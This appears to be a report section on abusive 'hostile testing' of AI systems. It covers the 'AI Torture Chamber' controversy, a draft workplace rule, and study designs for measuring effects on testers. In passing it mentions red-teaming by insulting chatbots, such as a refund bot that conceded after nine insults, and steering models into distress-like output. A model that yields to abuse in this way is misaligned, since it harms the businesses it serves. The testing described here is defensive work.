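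Cameron Berg, one of the three researchers behind *The Pain Axis*, objected on different grounds. Salvaggio quotes him condemning the project for producing "vivid distress on purpose" in ways that were "gratuitously cruel" and "corrupting". Berg's own paper also produced distress-like text on purpose, and its button experiments included 44,280 trials, some without the pain pattern. So his objection has to depend on the Chamber's distress being gratuitous. *The Pain Axis* commits to using the lowest strength that has a measurable effect when possible, avoiding needlessly extreme scenarios, and using as few test items as the statistics allow. The Chamber went far beyond the lowest effective strength. But the paper's experiments also raised the pattern's strength until models broke down into repetition, so the two projects differ in degree.

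Calling the project "corrupting" implies that it changed its builder or its readers, and nobody has measured whether it did. In the Gizmodo article *‘Torturing’ LLMs Is Not Real*, Hawking (2026) makes a claim that needs less evidence. He thinks the models feel nothing and the project wronged nobody, but that "harmless behavior can still be revealing". If someone at a party told him that they tortured language models in their free time, he would wonder what they were getting out of it.

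The question is reasonable, but Hawking doesn't know the answer. Someone who enjoys the begging shows a vice, while someone who wants to know when the text breaks down is just curious. Hawking was also describing a website that staged four scenarios with three models, and he says only that the builder was "apparently" responsible for it. The Stochastic Parrot found that news outlets had confused the builder's models with three that the builder's page attributes to an independent replication, so some people may have been judging the wrong person.

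Salvaggio's main reply to the uproar is that coverage and commentary treated an experiment on language as evidence that the model felt pain. He still thinks the effects of inducing simulated pain are worth discussing, whether or not the model experiences anything.

Both Salvaggio and Ferreira (2026), in *'AI Torture Chamber' triggers massive backlash for putting chatbots in simulated pain*, note that some critics reportedly sent the builder death threats. If so, the clearest mistreatment of a person in the affair came from people defending the models.

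### Judging the Chamber

Suppose an employee had proposed the same project at work. The measurements would be useful for safety because they show how a model behaves as its internal activity changes. A less cruel version would serve most of that purpose. The employee could use the lowest strength that answers the question and find where the output collapses in a few runs.

His attitude would be hard to judge from the code, but his manager could ask whether he would be just as interested if the stronger pattern produced gibberish without any pleading. The audience is the bigger problem, since lurid text about suffering is unpleasant to read, and a project with this name attracts people who want either to enjoy it or to punish someone for it. GitHub dealt with the audience without removing anything, by adding a content warning, according to a report cited by SmarterArticles.

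The manager should approve the measurements under a dull name and reject any public display of the replies. These restrictions would barely affect the research.

### A draft rule for staff

A rule based on these four judgements can be short:

> 1. Do not insult or threaten an AI system at length, or make it produce distress-like text, unless your work needs it and you can tell a colleague why in one sentence.
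> 2. Safety testing is exempt from rule 1. Testers may be as abusive as a test requires without asking permission, but they must write down what failure they are looking for and when they will stop.
> 3. If anyone will write or read distress-like text for more than five hours a week, or for longer than a month, someone outside the team reviews the plan. The reviewer asks whether fewer runs, a milder form or software would be enough, and who has to read the results.
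> 4. Keep insults to AI systems, and jokes about their distress, out of manuals, forms, charts and shared prompts, unless a test has shown that the work needs them.
> 5. These rules concern how we work and what we ask colleagues to read. We take no position here on whether AI systems feel anything. The rules do not cover swearing at a tool that has just failed.

Distress-like text is text that would suggest distress if a person had written it. The five hours and the month are judgements, loosely based on the finding that content moderators who saw distressing material daily were worse off than those who saw it weekly. The rule does not require anyone to say "please" because, as Sparrow argued, people can show vice toward a machine but hardly ever virtue.

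Unlike Anthropic's clause for users, the rule requires a review of prolonged tests. The tester at the bank would have to write only two lines. The rule does not cover the engineer's outbursts, so his manager would still have to ask him to keep them out of transcripts that colleagues read.

### How the rule can fail

The most dangerous failure is that testers become timid. Owen's refund chatbot gave in after nine insults, so a tester who stopped at four to stay out of trouble would have reported it as safe. The signs are milder scripts after the rule takes effect, testers asking for permission they don't need, and, most importantly, customers finding faults triggered by abuse that the red team missed. A manager can check by giving the team an old version of the chatbot with a known fault that abuse triggers. If the testers no longer find it, she should tell them again, in writing, that nobody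 will question their language during a test.

The review can also become a formality, where staff give every plan's purpose as "to assess robustness" and the reviewer approves each one within minutes. A string of approvals doesn't prove this, since the plans may all be good, but it soon becomes suspicious. If one plan in ten needed changes, a careful reviewer would approve 30 in a row unchanged only about 4% of the time. The manager could test the reviewer by slipping in a plan that asks for ten thousand runs where a hundred would do. If it passes, she should change the reviewer or have fewer plans reviewed more thoroughly.

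In other workplaces the rule becomes a way to police tone. People start reporting single swear words, or most complaints come from people who already dislike the colleague they are reporting. Someone may propose searching the logs for profanity, but that would mostly catch innocent people. In a similar search by Zeng and colleagues, most of the hits were not aimed at the assistant. The remedy is to reject any complaint that doesn't mention length, purpose or something a colleague had to read.

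Finally, staff may take the rule as an admission that models feel, despite its fifth item. An employee who complains that the model was in pain, rather than that the log was horrible to read, has misunderstood the rule. Other signs are that staff hesitate to shut down an agent or delete an old version, or treat a tester as a torturer. The manager should respond quickly if staff turn on a tester, because the tester is a person who can be hurt, and the threats against the Chamber's builder show how far such anger can go. She should defend the tester openly and explain that the rule exists for the staff. She should also check the company's training slides, since a single mention of "cruelty to the model" could have started the misunderstanding.

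## Measuring whether staff are changing

A firm can't tell whether staff are becoming harsher toward one another by checking whether they follow such a rule. It would have to measure how testers treat people before they start hostile work and again months later, then compare the change with that of similar staff who did other work. The first measurement is needed to distinguish testers who became harsher from those who always were. Without the comparison, the firm might blame testing for irritability caused by a bad year that affected everyone.

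### Behaviour toward people

The most direct outcome is the tone of testers' messages to colleagues. Everyone in the study could answer the same fictional email from a junior colleague who has made a mistake, as in the experiment by Bernays and colleagues. Raters who don't know what work each person does would then score the replies.

The scores are useful only if raters agree with one another. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), two people sorting GitHub comments into toxic and not toxic reached a kappa of 0.80. Subtler judgements are harder to agree on. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scoring conversations for skills such as resolving conflict reached only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice. An AI rater agreed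 with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, so software could do much of the scoring.

A study of testers should ask raters about respect and insults, because people tend to agree on these. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports good agreement on whether a comment was respectful (0.81 on a similar scale) or insulting (0.72), but less on whether it was dehumanising (0.55).

Ready-made toxicity filters are a poor substitute for human raters. *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) found that no general filter worked well enough on programmers' messages. The filters misjudged words with a technical meaning and messages in which people called themselves stupid. A later tool trained on code reviews does much better, but it detects only toxicity. Impatience and irony are the changes most likely to appear in an office,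 and *The Landscape of Toxicity* notes that these can be uncivil without being toxic.

A second outcome is colleagues' reports of how often in the past month a tester helped someone, interrupted or made a belittling remark. The best support for such reports comes from French schools. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that teachers' ratings correlated most strongly with pupils' behaviour and school outcomes, although researchers had expected them to be the worst measure. Teammates may be less reliable than teachers if the whole team has changed in the same way, so the reports should come from outside the team. Even then, a colleague who knows what the tester does all day may expect him to be harsh.

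The third possibility is a game with real money. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend up to 20 of their own tokens to reduce what another person had earned by counting emojis. Paying to reduce a stranger's earnings for no gain is spiteful, at least in the game. But Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, found that people's choices in such games explained their behaviour outside the laboratory poorly. Across earlier studies, the average correlation between game choices and outside behaviour was 0.14.

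A correlation that low would make games almost useless for this purpose. If hostile testing worsened everyday behaviour by d = 0.2, and affected behaviour in the game only through what the two have in common, the effect in the game would be about 0.03. Detecting it would take roughly 20,000 people per group.

The Tangram Help/Hurt Task, in which people choose easy or hard puzzles for someone who can win a prize by solving them, has better support. Kjaervik and colleagues (2024) pooled 52 studies with 11,060 participants and found that these choices correlated with other measures of helping and hurting, both momentary and lasting. A study of testers could use the task as a check on the emails. The emails should remain the main outcome because they are closest to what colleagues would experience.

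### Why empathy questionnaires are weak evidence

The easiest method is to ask testers how empathetic they are. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) combined 85 studies with 14,327 people and found that self-ratings explained about 1% of the variation in how well people recognised what others thought and felt. So a tester could sincerely report no change while becoming much worse at noticing that a colleague is upset.

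The tests may partly explain this result, since *Measures of empathy and compassion* notes that nobody knows how well laboratory tasks reflect behaviour in real settings. But even an accurate empathy score would be a poor guide to cruelty. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014), a meta-analysis of studies of adults, found a surprisingly weak link between the two. Testers also know which answer their employer would like, which could bias the scores.

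Scoring individuals on empathy also risks misjudging them. *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* warns that researchers have used poorly validated scales in ways that could malign vulnerable people. An autistic tester might get a low score and be thought callous without having treated anyone badly.

### A randomised trial with the public

In a trial, researchers could pay volunteers to use a chatbot for several hours a week over two months. They would randomly assign half to insult it at length and the other half to make the same requests neutrally.

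Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, provide a good model. They wanted to improve on the trial by Kühn and colleagues, whose players could roam around *Grand Theft Auto* without hurting anyone. They assigned 89 men to one of two versions of the game. One group had to kill as many characters as possible, and its members averaged 2,845 killings over seven hours of play in two weeks. The other group photographed characters in a version without violence. Before and after the two weeks, each man watched an actor apparently receive painful electric shocks, and rated how painful they were for the actor and how unpleasant to watch. The pain ratings favoured no effect over a loss of empathy by about 3 to 1, and the unpleasantness ratings by about 8 to 1.

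Large trials are feasible if they are short. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people online and had them talk to a flattering chatbot that carried one of three labels or none. Keeping that many people enrolled for two months would cost far more, and if those who hate insulting the chatbot drop out, the groups will no longer be comparable.

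The main bias is that people who insult a chatbot because a researcher told them to may react differently from people who choose to. Lengersdorff and colleagues raise the same doubt about their players. Paid volunteers resemble testers, who also abuse the model on instruction, more than they resemble users who do it for fun.

The wording of a recruitment advertisement can affect who volunteers. In *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland placed two almost identical advertisements in student newspapers. One sought men for "a psychological study of prison life" and the other left out "of prison life". The 30 men who answered the first described themselves as more aggressive, authoritarian and narcissistic, and less empathetic, than the 61 who answered the second. An advertisement for "hostile testing" would probably attract similar people. Random assignment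 would still make the two groups comparable, but the trial might miss an effect on gentler people, who are more reluctant to be hostile at the start and so have more room to change. Researchers should advertise a study of chatbots, explain both tasks before anyone signs up, and accept only people willing to do either.

### Rotating staff

A firm could instead rotate its own testers through two months of hostile testing and two months of neutral testing, in random order. Each tester serves as his own comparison, so lasting differences between people matter much less.

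The main bias is carry-over from one period to the next. Kühn and colleagues cite a suggestion that violent games make aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily for less than five minutes, so waiting a day before each measurement should be enough to avoid brief effects. A lasting change is harder to deal with because it would persist into the neutral months. Testers who did the hostile work first would then be equally harsh in both periods, and the study would measure only half the true effect. New employees are the best participants, because a study of testers who had already done hostile work for years might find no effect if the change happened before it began.

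### Comparing similar staff over several years

The third design follows testers and similar staff, such as engineers who test for ordinary bugs, for several years without changing anyone's job. Only this design observes the real work for as long as people do it. Its main bias is selection, since people who accept hostile work may differ from their colleagues from the start.

*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) compared 55 German conscripts who did military service with 74 who chose civilian service. The future soldiers were already less agreeable before they served (d = −0.33), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they changed afterwards. A larger German study, *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, found the same initial difference, but also found that recruits were less agreeable than a comparison group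 after training and five years later. With only 129 men, the first study could easily have missed an effect of that kind.

A firm that first measured its testers after a year on the job could mistake harshness they already had for an effect of the work. Measuring everyone before they start removes much of this problem, but not all of it, because people who start out harsher might have become harsher still in any other job.

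### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, this requires about 15.7/d² people in each. (The 15.7 is twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values of the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.)

People on the same team have the same manager and similar moods, so ten teammates provide less information than ten unrelated people. If whole teams of ten do the same kind of work and the correlation within teams is 0.05, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45.

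| Effect (d) | Same effect as r | People per group | People per group, in whole teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 20 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 175 | 253 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 393 | 570 |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | about 1,090 | about 1,580 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | about 4,360 | about 6,320 |

A firm that splits 40 testers into two groups can therefore expect to detect only effects of about 0.9 or larger. The plausible effects estimated earlier in this report are at most about 0.3, even for testers.

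Measuring people before and after helps if the measure is stable, meaning that people who score high once tend to score high again. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* reports an average stability of 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for behavioural tasks. If these figures held for measures of harshness, adjusting for the first score would cut the number of people needed from 393 to about 142 with a questionnaire, but only to about 313 with a task. Questionnaires would therefore require fewer people, but they are less informative about behaviour.

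Rotating testers through neutral months reduces the number needed even further. With 40 testers, this design could detect an effect as small as about 0.28 if stability is 0.80, or 0.46 if stability is 0.45. If the effect lasted through the neutral months, the smallest detectable effect would double in each case.

### What a null result from one firm means

Suppose a firm compares 20 hostile testers with 20 others and finds no difference. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 0.6 standard deviations worse to 0.6 better. If it were 0.2, a study this size would detect it only about one time in ten, and any statistically significant estimate would be at least three times the true size. Few people expect hostile testing to change staff dramatically, and the firm could conclude only that it probably doesn't.

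Firms would have to pool their data to learn more. Detecting an effect of 0.2 among whole teams would take 1,140 people, or 29 firms with 40 participants each. Detecting an effect of 0.12 would take 79 such firms, and that many probably don't exist. The participating firms would need to use the same emails, raters and dates. They would also need to commit to publication before seeing any results, because those with embarrassing figures might otherwise withdraw.

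They should also publish an analysis plan in advance that names one main outcome, the date of the main measurement, how the analysis will handle people who leave, and the smallest effect that would matter. Testing more outcomes requires a stricter threshold for significance to keep false alarms rare. Kühn and colleagues ran 208 tests and had to lower theirs from 0.05 to 0.00024. Even three equally important outcomes would raise the number of people needed per group from 393 to about 524.

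### Keeping the study from becoming surveillance

A firm that can score the tone of 40 invented emails can also score every real email its staff send. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an AI agent that would "actively monitor and regulate" the tone of programmers' comments on each other's code. Many employees would resent this. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), found that 70% of the public would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

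British law limits how employers can monitor staff, and the same limits would be sensible elsewhere. According to the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, employers must state why they are monitoring, collect no more than they need and choose the least intrusive method. They should assess the risks first and consult staff early. They can rarely rely on consent, because employees may feel unable to refuse. The trade union Community (2021) gives a rare exception, an anonymous, opt-in survey that staff can decline without consequences.

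A study of testers should stay as close to that exception as it can. It should use invented emails instead of real mailboxes. Outside researchers should hold the answers, and managers should never learn who took part. Participants can link their own answers over time with a code that only they know, but the data may still not be fully anonymous, so the firm needs to assess the risks. Colleagues should report on a tester only if the tester has agreed.

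The firm should receive results only for groups, both to protect privacy and because individual scores could be badly wrong. *The reliability paradox* explains that a task can consistently show a difference between conditions and still be too noisy to rank the people who take it. A manager who used the puzzle task to identify the cruellest member of a red team might do little better than choosing at random.

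The ICO also warns of "function creep", in which employers gradually use information for purposes beyond the original one. A fixed date for deleting the data is the best protection, because after that date no new manager can use the scores.

### Results that should change the rule

The firm should decide before the first measurement what it will do about each possible result. These thresholds are judgements, and they assume a comparison with neutral work:

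| Result | Change to the rule for staff |
|---|---|
| A large study finds an effect of 0.2 or more a month after the hostile work ends | Have software send the abuse where it can, and cap the hours of improvised abuse |
| The effect appears the same day but has gone by the next | Keep testers from reviewing colleagues or answering customers straight after a session |
| A large study excludes any effect of 0.1 or more | Drop limits meant to protect colleagues, and keep those that protect testers from distress |
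| One small firm finds nothing | None |
| One small firm finds a large effect | Rotate testers for now, and repeat the study elsewhere |
| Testers become more distressed | Reduce their exposure, whatever the other results |

Excluding an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,700 people per group, so only a trial with the public is likely to be large enough. None of these results would affect the draft rule's item against insults in manuals and shared prompts, because that item is meant to spare colleagues from reading the insults.
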